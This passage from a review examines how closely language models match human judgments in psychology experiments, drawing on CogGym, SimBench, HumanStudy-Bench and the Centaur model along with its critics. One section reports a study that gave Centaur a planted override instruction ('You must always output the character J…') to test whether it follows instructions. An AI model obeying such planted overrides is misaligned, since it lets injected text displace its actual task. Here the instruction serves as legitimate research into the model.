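| | Probability Alignment Score | Effect Consistency Score |
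|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, demographic details | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5 Nano, no added role | 0.36 | 0.25 |

Gemini would be the better choice for a researcher who wants to know whether an effect is likely to appear. Choosing the strongest of several interventions requires knowing the relative sizes of their effects, and GPT-5 Nano would be better for that, though its score of 0.25 is still poor.

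CogGym's two scores also rank some models differently, but by small margins. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a higher R² for text than Claude Opus 4.7 (0.59 to 0.55) but a worse divergence (0.11 to 0.10, where lower is better). GPT-4o is better than GPT-5.2 by 0.01 on R² but worse by 0.02 on divergence. The standard errors are about 0.03 for R² and 0.01 for divergence, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

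Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained further on the human responses in Psych-101. Binz and colleagues found that this training improved the model's log-likelihood on tasks it hadn't seen, with an average effect size of 0.28. But on CogGym's text experiments, Centaur has an R² of 0.42, lower than the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B's 0.48.

The two results don't contradict each other. Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with its base model, whereas the Llama model in CogGym is the assistant version. The experiments and the task also differed. Centaur learned to predict a person's next response from a transcript of the session so far. CogGym gives it a single trial with no history and requires an answer in JSON, so the unfamiliar prompt may explain part of its lower score.

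## How closely current models match human judgments

CogGym has the broadest set of scores for recent models. The scores date from September 2026 and cover fifty models, most released between spring 2024 and spring 2026. The table gives the best score any model achieved. Higher R² and lower divergence are better.

| | Best model | Guessing | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R², text | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
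| R², images | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| R², video | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Divergence, text | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Divergence, images | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Divergence, video | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.07 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has all three of the best R² scores. On text, the best divergence is nearly four fifths of the way from guessing to the human reference. On video, it is less than a fifth of the way, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash (0.32 and 0.35) did worse than an even spread of answers.

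Most models score well below the best. The average R² is 0.39 for text, 0.29 for images and 0.14 for video. Among the fifteen models that took all three kinds of experiment, R² was 0.13 lower for images and 0.26 lower for video than for text, after adjusting for differences between studies, so the drop isn't only due to differences in which models can handle images and video.

CogGym also sorts the experiments into five topics: other people's minds, causes, moral judgment, language and physical reasoning. Gemini agrees with people least on physical reasoning, where its average R² is 0.33 for images and 0.24 for video. But topic is a poor guide to how well a model will do, because within a single topic Gemini matches people almost perfectly in some experiments and scores near chance in others. Scores can differ widely even between experiments from the same paper.

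### The uncertain video score

Gemini's video score of 0.43 is less robust than its other scores. When only experiments with reliable human data are counted, the video score falls to 0.23 (62 experiments), while the text score stays at 0.59 and the image score drops only from 0.58 to 0.53. The CogGym paper explains how the team selected the 62 experiments, but not why the video score falls so much.

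If Gemini has a score for all 85 video experiments, the other 23 must average about 0.97:

(85 × 0.43 − 62 × 0.23) / 23 = 0.97

That is higher than the 0.92 expected from a new sample of people, so it probably doesn't reflect real agreement. Experiments with very few items could produce such a high value. With only two items, R² is 1 whenever the ratings differ, because a straight line can pass through any two points.

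The two averages may also not be fully comparable. Qwen3.5 Flash averaged 0.49 on all 91 text experiments and 0.57 on the 80 with reliable data. Its average on the other 11 would then have to be slightly negative, which is impossible for R². Some models have no results for some experiments, which might explain the discrepancy, but the paper doesn't list which results are missing for each model.

For now, 0.23 is the safer figure. It weakens the finding about physical reasoning, because Gemini's 0.24 on physical videos looks low compared with 0.43 but not with 0.23.

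### Is agreement improving?

CogGym concludes that larger and more recent models reproduce human judgments better. The evidence for size is strong. Among open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network, R² correlates at about 0.8 with the logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network). On text, R² for Meta's Llama 3 models from 2024 rises from 0.10 with 1 billion parameters to 0.25 with 3 billion, 0.35 with 8 billion and 0.48 with 70 billion.

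The evidence that release date matters is much weaker. Newer models also tend to be larger, so the team used a regression to estimate how much R² changes per year among open-weight models of the same size. R² rose by 0.010 for text, 0.043 for images and 0.026 for video, but only the video result was statistically significant. Release date had no significant relationship with divergence for any type of stimulus. The image estimate is the largest but also uncertain, partly because fewer open-weight models have image scores, so newer models may well be improving on images.

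A newer and larger model can do worse. Llama 4 Maverick, released in 2025 with about 400 billion parameters, scored 0.40 on text, below the older 70-billion-parameter model. But it uses only a small part of its network for each token, so its total size may be a poor measure of its capacity.

The regression can't include OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's leading models, because these companies don't publish their sizes. OpenAI's models show no progress on text but a clear gain on images:

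| | Text R² | Image R² |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 0.51 | 0.47 |

The standard errors are about 0.03, so the differences on text could easily be due to chance, but the rise on images is too large for that. Google's models, however, improved on text, from 0.51 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.59 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Progress therefore looks steady on images, but on text it depends on the company.

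An earlier summary of the project by Wu and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion, that progress had "largely stagnated". It covered 320 experiments and 35 models, and most of the models had an R² between 0.23 and 0.33. The human reference was 0.85. If that figure was uncorrected, the Spearman–Brown formula would raise it to 0.92, so the higher human references in September don't necessarily mean the data were better. The changed conclusion about progress is harder to explain. By September the collection had 62 fewer experiments and 15 more models, and the paper doesn't say how these changes affected the trend.

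Over the same two years, the leading models came close to full marks on well-known tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and programming. The CogGym team suggests that current training suits problems with checkable answers. Developers can generate large numbers of mathematics and coding exercises, mark the answers automatically and reward the model for correct ones, but they can't do this for ratings of how much blame someone deserves.

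This explanation is plausible for judgments about blame or the meaning of a remark. It is less plausible for physical reasoning, where many questions have right answers and Gemini does especially badly. The team's explanation there is that the properties of objects are hard to work out from complex pictures and videos. The paper tests neither explanation. Rates of progress are also hard to compare when one score is a percentage of correct answers and the other is an R².

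The September results don't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The company Elorian tested both on questions about pictures that people can answer intuitively. In one example from Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (October 2026), horses are pulling ploughs and the question is whether the chains are bearing the load. The chains are visibly taut, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each answered in all three attempts that they hang slack. The newer models evidently haven't mastered physical scenes, but the examples don't show how common such errors are, because Elorian picked ones that all three models got wrong. The test also measures correctness rather than agreement with people.

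### Predicting how a group divides

Some comparisons test only a model's predictions of how people would answer, not its own answers. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) combines 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, choices between gambles, personality questionnaires and ratings of jokes. The participants came from more than 130 countries.

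They tested 45 models. Assistant models stated a percentage for each option, and for base models the researchers read the probabilities directly. The score is:

S = 100 × (1 − distance from people to the model / distance from people to an even spread)

The distance is the share of answers that would have to move, as in Meister and colleagues' tests. On the ball question, people divided 70%, 25% and 5%, so an even spread has a distance of 37%. A model that predicted 65%, 25% and 10% would have a distance of 5% and score 86. One that predicted the ball every time would have a distance of 30% and score 18. (In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula fails on questions where people really do divide evenly.)

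Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 40.8, followed by GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 at about 34.5. Most of the models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0, which is worse than assuming an even split.

CogGym's divergence scores can be roughly converted to SimBench's scale. Its best text score is 0.10, compared with 0.28 for an even spread across the answers, which converts to about 64. The best scores for images and video convert to 42 and 14. CogGym measures distance differently and includes newer models, so this comparison doesn't show that its questions are easier. But it does show that SimBench's 40.8 and CogGym's text divergence of 0.10 are closer than they look.

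The models did best on opinion surveys and worse on gambles and moral dilemmas, where people choose an action. On questionnaires about manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs, and on ratings of jokes, even the best models often did worse than assuming that answers were spread evenly across the options. Extra reasoning made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.8 without a reasoning budget and 39.5 with one, while o4-mini rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning effort.

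Five of the strongest models also did 1 to 5 points worse on average when predicting a particular group's answers. The loss was about 10 points for groups defined by how religious they are and about 1 point for men or women. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ a lot, so the loss on ordinary questions is probably smaller.

SimBench also gives some support to the CogGym team's view that skill at mathematics and agreement with people develop separately. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on a test of broad academic knowledge, but at only 0.48 with scores on a mathematics competition. With so few models, however, the true second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9.

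### Reproducing published effects

The most favourable results come from studies that check whether models reproduce the effects in published experiments. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 on 156 experiments from leading social science journals. Participants in these experiments read about a situation and respond to it. *Nature Computational Science* published the final version of the paper in 2025.

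Depending on the model, 73% to 81% of the main effects replicated. A main effect is the overall difference that one change makes, such as people blaming a manager more when the harm was foreseeable. For interactions, in which one change alters the effect of another, the rate was 46% to 63%. An example is foreseeability mattering more for managers than for junior staff. Both rates were lower for studies on sensitive topics such as race, gender and ethics.

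In experiments where people showed no effect, the study's models produced a statistically significant one 68% to 83% of the time, about as often as they reproduced a real effect. A significant effect in simulated participants is therefore almost no evidence that people will show one, though the direction of the effect may be more informative. These results make it hard to accept Tsinghua University's claim, in announcing the study, that models can replicate such experiments with high consistency, "matching human responses".

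Cui and colleagues also found that the models' effects were about two to three times as large as people's. Simulated answers vary less, so even a small difference between conditions can reach significance. Some of the original null results may also have missed real effects, but that is unlikely to explain such a high rate.

New human samples replicate published findings less often than these models do. Aarhus University's *Replicability under the microscope* describes how 292 researchers retested findings from 164 studies in the social and behavioural sciences. About half of the findings replicated, often with weaker effects than originally reported. The human and model replications used different studies, so their rates aren't directly comparable. But a model that replicates 80% of published effects may be reproducing some that aren't real, and a higher replication rate doesn't make it more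 like people.

Hewitt and colleagues found a high correlation between GPT-4's forecasts and the real effects. This is stronger evidence because the correlation depends on the direction and relative size of the effects.

### Twelve classic studies, and the claim about flagship models

Results on HumanStudy-Bench are much less favourable. Liu and colleagues chose twelve studies for it, four each on individual thinking, strategic games and social psychology. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest Probability Alignment Score, at only about 0.50.

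Scores for individual statistical tests clustered near 0 and near 1, so a model usually either showed an effect clearly or missed it. Gemini's score of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean that it resembled people moderately well in every study. Mistral Small Creative, with nothing added to the prompt, averaged 0.53 on the strategic games but 0.02 on the social psychology studies.

Liu and colleagues also report that expensive "flagship" models did no better than the others. The ten models they tested provide little support for this, because most come from their companies' smaller or faster ranges, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast. The study included none of OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's largest models.

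The narrower claim that a larger model isn't always better has more support. With nothing added to the prompt, the 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS scored 0.42 and the 120-billion-parameter version scored 0.29. Nearly all of the difference comes from the studies of individual thinking, where the smaller model scored 0.59 and the larger one 0.26. On CogGym's text experiments, the larger model scored slightly higher, at 0.49 to 0.46.

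The choice of studies may explain why model size helps in CogGym but not in HumanStudy-Bench. Several of HumanStudy-Bench's studies of individual thinking concern biases such as anchoring. A more capable model may avoid these biases and score lower because it no longer matches people, much as ChatGPT-4 stopped making human mistakes on the bat puzzle. CogGym mostly leaves out such experiments.

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) also found that larger models did better. It covers nine laboratory experiments on business operations and counts an effect as replicated if it is significant at the 0.01 level. The smallest Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, failed to replicate six of the nine, while the 72-billion version replicated seven. Nine experiments are too few to settle whether size helps, but the result makes it harder to generalise from the twelve experiments in HumanStudy-Bench.

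### Why the verdicts differ

Cui and colleagues compare differences between conditions, while CogGym's R² compares every item. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose an experiment has two conditions with three stories each, and people and two models give these average ratings:

| | First condition | Second condition | Difference between conditions | R² with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
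| People | 30, 40, 50 | 60, 70, 80 | 30 | |
| Model A | 50, 40, 30 | 80, 70, 60 | 30 | 0.29 |

Model A reproduces the effect exactly but ranks the stories within each condition backwards. It would be a complete success if judged by the effect alone, but its R² is only 0.29.

The reverse can happen when the stories differ much more than the conditions do:

| | First condition | Second condition | Difference between conditions | R² with people |
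|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20, 50, 80 | 25, 55, 85 | 5 | |
| Model B | 20, 50, 80 | 20, 50, 80 | 0 | 0.99 |

Model B has an almost perfect R² but completely misses the effect the researcher designed the experiment to find. A model with a high CogGym score may therefore fail to reproduce an experiment's main finding, and one with a high replication rate may still judge individual cases differently from people.

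This can't explain why Cui and colleagues' models did so much better than those in HumanStudy-Bench, since both studies compare effects. The materials probably matter more. Cui and colleagues used tasks that involve reading about a situation and responding to it, which suits a language model well, whereas HumanStudy-Bench includes economic games and classic biases. Cui and colleagues also used the leading models of their time. Finally, the two results measure different things, since Cui and colleagues' 80% is a replication rate and HumanStudy-Bench's 0.50 is an alignment score.

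### Different models fail on the same experiments

In CogGym, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly agree and disagree with people on the same experiments. For example, when asked which object was under a cloth, 97% of participants correctly chose the bicycle. Gemini and GPT-5.2 chose a table every time, and Claude did so in nine runs out of ten. The pattern is similar in the operations experiments, where nearly all of the 11 models failed at least one experiment, most often a study of how waiting time affects what customers buy.

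The CogGym team infers that an experiment's difficulty depends mostly on the task, and that switching to another company's model is unlikely to close the gap with people. The point about switching seems sound for the models they tested. But those models were all given the same prompt and stimuli, and scored against the same human averages. If the prompt left out something that participants saw, all of the models would do badly for a reason unrelated to how they judge.

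When one leading model agrees with people on an experiment and another doesn't, the prompt contains enough information for at least one model, which helps to rule out missing information as the cause of the disagreement. In their earlier summary, Wu and colleagues reported that only 2.5% of text experiments were hard for every model. In 27.6% of the video experiments, no model's ratings reached a correlation of 0.2 with people's. With 20 items, random ratings would reach 0.2 about one time in five, so at least one of dozens of models would probably do so by luck. The low figure for text is therefore weak evidence that the text prompts work. The figure for video is more worrying, although far fewer models can take those experiments.

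## How training changes a model's resemblance to people

Models from different companies differ in size, training text and much else, so comparing them can't show why one resembles people more than another. A base model and its post-trained version make a cleaner comparison because they start from the same network and training text. If one predicts people's judgments better, post-training is the likely reason.

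Binz and colleagues made this comparison in May 2026 for the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. They used negative log-likelihood to measure how well each model predicted people's responses in Psych-201. The base model predicted them better in almost every pairing.

| Type of post-training | What it teaches | Average loss compared with the base model (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Following users' requests | 0.11 |
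| Reasoning | Working step by step to a correct answer | 0.14 |
| Vision | Handling images as well as text | 0.07 |

These effects are small, but they have grown. Qwen's instruction-tuned models fell short of their base models in predicting people by an average of 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so Qwen3.5's instruction-tuned models don't necessarily predict people worse than Qwen2's did. The trend covers only one company's models, and it can't show which change in post-training was responsible.

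Post-trained models did worse than base models in every area of psychology that Binz and colleagues examined. The gap was largest in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people use and understand language. Psycholinguistic tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical and saying the first word that comes to mind. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on these tasks because they are trained only to predict human language, while post-training gives them a different goal. For reasoning, they suggest that base models pick up people's mental shortcuts from human text, and that training for correct answers overwrites those shortcuts.

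The explanation for reasoning fits the results on the bat puzzle, where the human mistake largely disappeared from later models. But post-training doesn't always replace human errors with correct answers. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) cites an earlier study in which instruction tuning introduced cognitive biases that the base models lacked. Binz and colleagues didn't test either explanation directly. A direct test could, for example, train a model on mathematics alone and measure it before and after.

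### More than overconfidence

Post-training tends to make a model's answers less varied, and overconfidence worsens the log-likelihood even if the most likely answer stays the same. In experiments with a fixed set of choices, Binz and colleagues also found that a post-trained model's most likely answer matched people's responses less often than its base model's did. Overconfidence alone would not change how often they match, so post-training must also change which answer gets the most probability.

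Overconfidence therefore can't be the only cause, but it could still be the main one. Researchers could test this by making the models' probabilities less extreme, as Meister and colleagues did in their survey tests, and checking how much of the gap remains.

An unfamiliar format probably doesn't explain why the instruction-tuned models did worse. They learn from conversations in which special markers separate the user's turns from the model's, and the transcripts in the main tests had no such markers. But when Binz and colleagues added each model's usual markers, the instruction-tuned models did even worse, especially the Qwen3 models.

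The result depends on reading probabilities directly from the model, so a reasoning model cannot reason before each response. Post-trained models may also contain more information about people than these probabilities show, as GPT-4 did in Meister and colleagues' tests. The finding matters most to researchers who treat an assistant as a participant and sample its immediate answers, because those samples come from the same probabilities.

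### Training on what people do

Post-training may reduce a model's resemblance to people because developers train it to produce replies that people rate highly, and people may well prefer a long, careful reply that they would never write themselves. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) distinguishes this preference training from training on people's behaviour, and finds that preference training doesn't by itself make a model more human-like and can make it less so. The assistants' replies were longer and less varied than people's. Further training on replies that people had written on Reddit or StackExchange removed a substantial part of the difference.

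Centaur applies the same idea to psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues trained the base model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101 (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, *Nature*, 2025). Psych-101, a smaller predecessor of Psych-201, contains 10.7 million choices, mostly from experiments on learning and decision-making.

Training left the original network unchanged and adjusted only small added parts, equal to 0.15% of its parameters, to raise the probability of each response a person had made. The model received the instructions, stimuli and feedback as context but was not trained to predict them. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor.

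Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and first tested it on the rest. Its negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the base model and 0.56 for specialised cognitive models. Each specialised model is a small set of equations for one sort of task, such as a rule for how much a reward raises a player's estimate of a slot machine's value. Centaur beat these models in all but one experiment. Its improvement over the base model had an effect size of 0.20. The typical probability given to a person's actual response rose from 0.56 with the base model to 0.64 with Centaur.

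Other tests used experiments that weren't in Psych-101. One was a new version of the two-step task. In the standard version, the player picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other's. The player then asks one of two aliens there for treasure. Suppose a ship takes its less common route and the alien hands over treasure. A player who repeats what worked will pick the same ship again, while one who thinks about the routes will pick the other ship, because it is more likely to fly to that planet.

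The new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. On 9,702 choices, the results were:

| | Negative log-likelihood | Typical probability of the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Specialised cognitive model | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Base Llama | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Guessing | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Psych-101 already included the spaceship version, so this test mainly changed the story. Centaur also beat both rivals on a version of the horizon task with a third option. On logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data, Centaur scored 1.65 and the base model scored 1.92.

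The comparison with specialised models isn't entirely even. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that researchers normally fit such a model to one person's choices and test it on that person's remaining trials. Here the specialised models used one set of parameters for everybody and had to predict the choices of people whose data they hadn't been fitted to. Centaur also had to predict new people's choices, but the transcript gave it each person's earlier choices, so it could adjust to that person's habits in a way the specialised models couldn't.

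### Patterns in earlier choices

Access to a person's earlier choices can make later ones much easier to predict. Suppose a player picks the left slot machine 55 times and then the right one 45 times. A program that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice is right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first, without any information about the rules or which choices won.

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu traced much of Centaur's advantage to such patterns. They ran the original model with either the task information or the earlier choices removed. Centaur still beat the specialised models without the task information. On other tasks, it did worse than those models without the earlier choices.

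Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further by giving Centaur false instructions. They took four tasks on which it had predicted people especially well and changed the text in three ways. One version had no instructions. Another had neither instructions nor descriptions of the trials, only the keys the person pressed. The third replaced the instructions with a command that began "You must always output the character J when you see the token" and said that this rule overrode all others. The token was the pair of angle brackets that comes before every response in a transcript.

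| What Centaur received | Tasks on which it beat the specialised models |
|---|---|
| Trials without instructions | 4 of 4 |
| Trials with the false instruction | 4 of 4 |
| Only the keys pressed | 2 of 4 |

On two of the tasks, Centaur also did better with missing or false instructions than the original Llama did with the full text. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

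Liu and Ding measured how much probability Centaur gave to the keys that people had pressed, not whether its answers were correct. Press coverage has described their experiment inaccurately. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives the false instruction as "Please choose option A" and reports that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers.

The false instruction is a weaker test than it seems, because Centaur was trained to predict what a person would press, not to obey commands. If the transcript shows that the person pressed I five times and J five times in the first ten trials, despite the supposed rule, it is sensible to predict that they will keep ignoring it. Deleting the instructions has a similar problem, because the trials reveal much of the task. In a task about planting trees, for example, each trial describes a tree and reports the points the person got, or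 would have got, by planting it.

The bare key presses contain no such clues, so they provide the strongest evidence. On two tasks, Centaur predicted people's choices better from the key presses alone than the specialised models did with the stimuli and rewards. It can therefore do well on these tasks without modelling how people respond to the stimuli or rewards. But the specialised models also evidently miss some regularity in how one choice follows another.

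Centaur does use the rest of the text, since its predictions on all four tasks were significantly better with the original transcript than with any of the altered versions. Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, told Live Science that the study doesn't refute the broader programme but is enough to shift the burden of proof.

### When Centaur plays by itself

A researcher who wants to try out an experiment on Centaur has no human choices to give it, so Centaur must make every choice itself and respond to the results. This is a different test from predicting a person's next choice. The program that always predicts a repeat would fail it, because it would pick one slot machine and never switch.

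In the *Nature* paper, Binz and colleagues report three such simulations with good results. On the horizon task, Centaur earned about as much as people, an average of 54.1 compared with 52.8. It also showed a similar level of directed exploration, which GPT-3 had lacked.

Namazova and colleagues ran their own simulations and found much less resemblance. In one game, the first of two slot machines paid out 80% of the time and the second 20%. After 50 trials, these rates swapped without warning. People usually notice the change and switch machines within several trials. On average over 32 runs, Centaur shifted only weakly toward the machine that now paid more. In some runs it never switched, and in others it chose the two machines about equally often, as if at random. The ordinary post-trained Llama 3.1 70B predicted individual choices less well than Centaur but adapted more clearly when it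 played on its own. The choices the models had to predict came from a simple learning model rather than from people, so this game mainly tests whether a model adapts at all.

The two groups' findings conflict on the horizon task. Namazova and colleagues report that Centaur failed to reproduce the effect of having more choices left, which the task was designed to measure. Binz and colleagues estimated how much each player valued information in the simulated games, while Namazova and colleagues tracked how often the player chose the better machine from trial to trial. This difference might explain the conflict, and applying both analyses to the same games would show whether it does.

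The third task was the Wisconsin card sorting test, which wasn't in Centaur's training data. A specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did and also played more like people. Centaur made far more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

These results show that a good score for predicting the next response is not enough reason to use Centaur as a simulated participant in a sequential task. They don't make its predictions any less accurate.

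### Prediction and explanation

Some critics would object to Centaur even if it passed all these tests. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the Centaur team didn't test the model severely enough on the effects that matter most to psychological theory. It also says the model lacks the basic limits of a human mind, so it behaves implausibly when researchers make simple changes to an experiment. Even if Centaur behaved like a person, the paper argues, it's unclear what anyone would learn about how people think, because predicting behavior isn't the same as explaining it.

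Short-term memory shows why the missing limits matter. According to a 2025 news report in *Science*, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, the Bristol psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits. People manage about seven. Psych-101 includes a digit span task, so Centaur was trained on transcripts in which people forget. It could learn to predict errors on lists of ordinary length without having a limited memory itself, since the digits remain in its prompt. A theory of memory should explain why people can't remember 256 digits, but Centaur doesn't have that limit.

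*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues more generally that comparing only outputs gives the same score to two systems that produce the same responses, even if one thinks and the other doesn't. Inferring a human-like mind from matching behaviour requires functionalism, roughly the view that a mind is defined by what it does and not by what it's made of. The paper criticises the Centaur team for assuming this view without defending it, though they may be right to hold it.

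Specialised cognitive models also get their support from matching people's behaviour, but their equations specify a mechanism. If a model contains a rule for how people learn from rewards, a researcher can work out what the rule predicts when rewards become less reliable, then run an experiment that could show the rule is wrong. Centaur also predicts behaviour in new experiments, but a failed prediction doesn't point to any particular idea about the mind that needs to change.

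Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition and towards a model of behaviour without cognition. He notes that the Centaur team's first draft, in 2024, presented it as the first true unified model of human cognition, and that the published version made a weaker claim. In *Nature*, the team describe turning the model into a unified theory as the next step, so they don't claim that prediction alone is enough for one. They argue that a good predictor can help researchers find explanations, and they give an example.

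In their example, people chose between two products, each with positive or negative ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The team gave the data to another language model, DeepSeek-R1, and asked it to explain the choices. One explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there's a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The team turned this into a formal model and scored it with the Akaike information criterion, which penalises both poor fit and complexity, so lower is better. Its score of 181.7 was better than those of the three strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur's 72.5.

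The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the new rule got wrong. In all of them, people had chosen a product that had fewer positive ratings but that a more reliable expert had liked. This suggested that people combine the number of positive ratings with the reliability of the experts, instead of using reliability only to break ties. A model that used a weighted average of both scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and a person can understand it.

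Centaur contributed to this gain in explanation by showing which of the remaining errors were predictable. But the gain comes from one task with fewer than 100 participants, and the result is another specialised model rather than a step towards a unified one. The method could also mislead researchers if Centaur predicts some choices well because it has detected a habit of repeating the last response. They could mistake that habit for part of how people weigh expert opinions.

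### Better on Psych-201, worse on CogGym

The Centaur team didn't respond to Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's study. But in the Psych-201 paper, Binz and colleagues, including several people who built Centaur, report a test relevant to the criticism. Centaur improved on tasks outside its training data (effect size 0.28, standard error 0.10), which shows that post-training can increase a model's resemblance to people if the training data consist of what people did.

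Centaur can't have achieved this just by memorising its training experiments. But the test doesn't resolve Xie and Zhu's objection, because the new transcripts also contain each person's earlier choices. If Centaur has learned to exploit patterns in those choices, that skill would carry over to new tasks.

On CogGym's text experiments, however, Centaur did slightly worse than the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B. The two tests differ in almost every respect:

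| | Psych-201 | CogGym |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur's rival | The base version of Llama | The post-trained version |
| What Centaur reads | The person's session so far | The instructions and one trial |
| What Centaur provides | A probability for the person's response | An answer in JSON |
| Measure | Negative log-likelihood | R² |
| Result | Better (d = 0.28) | Worse (0.42 to 0.48) |

The difference of 0.06 on CogGym could be partly due to chance. Each score has a standard error of about 0.03, so the difference would have a standard error of about 0.04 if the errors were independent. The comparison is probably more precise than that because the models were tested on the same experiments, but Wu and colleagues don't report a test of this difference.

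The conflict may disappear if Centaur is compared with the base version of Llama, but CogGym has no score for that version. The published scores therefore don't show whether training on Psych-101 helped or hurt Centaur on CogGym. If the base version scored 0.35, for example, that training would have raised the score to 0.42, and Meta's own post-training would have raised it to 0.48.

The measures can also disagree about which of two models is better. Suppose people answer four yes-or-no questions:

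| | Share answering yes (%) | R² | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35, 45, 55, 65 | | |
| Overconfident model | 5, 35, 65, 95 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Cautious model | 50, 55, 45, 50 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The overconfident model gets a perfect R², but its log-likelihood is worse than the 0.69 for guessing. The cautious model has the better log-likelihood, though its predictions barely reflect how the questions differ. Training on individual responses teaches a model to avoid overconfidence, but that alone doesn't raise its R². This could explain some of the conflict, but checking would require computing both measures on the same trials.

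Some indirect evidence suggests that the absence of earlier choices may hurt Centaur's performance on CogGym. Xie and Zhu found that Centaur lost its lead on some tasks when they removed the choice history, which CogGym never provides. But their experiments differed from CogGym's, and no published result shows how Centaur would do on CogGym's trials if it could see a participant's previous answers.

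CogGym's JSON format is another plausible but untested cause. Post-training taught the ordinary Llama to follow formatting instructions, but Centaur comes from the base model and never had that training. Researchers could rewrite CogGym's trials as transcripts and measure the probability Centaur assigns to each answer. If Centaur's R² rose well above 0.42, the format would be at least partly responsible.

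The subjects also differ, with Psych-101 mostly covering learning and decision-making and CogGym covering commonsense reasoning. Centaur's improvement on logical reasoning suggests that its training can help with a new subject, but Centaur was also given participants' earlier answers in that test. To separate these explanations, researchers could give base Llama, post-trained Llama and Centaur the same new trials, with and without a participant's earlier answers, and score all three with both measures.

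## What can cause a mismatch

A low R² shows that a model's answers differ from people's, but it doesn't explain why. Even if the experiment was converted faithfully, there are at least five possible causes. The model may misperceive the stimulus, for example by placing an object in the wrong part of a picture. It may misread the task and answer a different question. It may be more capable than people and avoid a mistake that most of them make. It may start from different assumptions, for example that speakers always mean exactly what they say. Or it may favour the same answer as people but with far more certainty.

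Each cause predicts a different result when researchers change the experiment:

| Possible cause | What to try | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Misperceives the stimulus | Ask what the picture shows, then replace it with an accurate description | The model describes the picture wrongly, and its answer moves towards people's when it gets the description |
| Misreads the task | Reword the question and add trials with an obvious answer | The model fails the obvious trials, or the mismatch appears with only one wording |
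| Is more capable than people | Use questions with an answer key, then limit the model's advantage | The model is more accurate than people, and the limit makes it more like them |
| Reasons from different assumptions | Measure the assumption separately, then state people's assumption in the prompt | The assumptions differ, and the answer moves when the prompt supplies people's |
| Is more certain than people | Make the model's probabilities less extreme | The model's favourite answer was already people's, and the adjusted probabilities fit |

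These tests can mislead if, for instance, researchers replace a picture with text, which may leave the model less reasoning to do. The sentence "the pirates walked past the map" states only the fact that matters, so a fair description would also include the trees, the shoreline and everything else in the scene.

### Four severe disagreements

Wu and colleagues describe four trials on which leading models, each answering ten times, disagree sharply with people. They chose these trials by ranking every item by the gap between the models' average and people's, giving more weight to items on which people agreed with each other. The four trials are therefore among the worst cases and are weak evidence about typical ones.

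| | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is 41 likely after 15, 39 and 35? | 18% yes (11 people) | 100% yes | 100% yes | 100% yes |
| Chance that a laptop that "cost $51" cost exactly that | 19% (66 people) | 100% | About 80% | 90–95% in five runs, 10% in five |
| Chose the table when a bicycle was under the cloth | 3% (29 people) | 100% | 100% | 90% |
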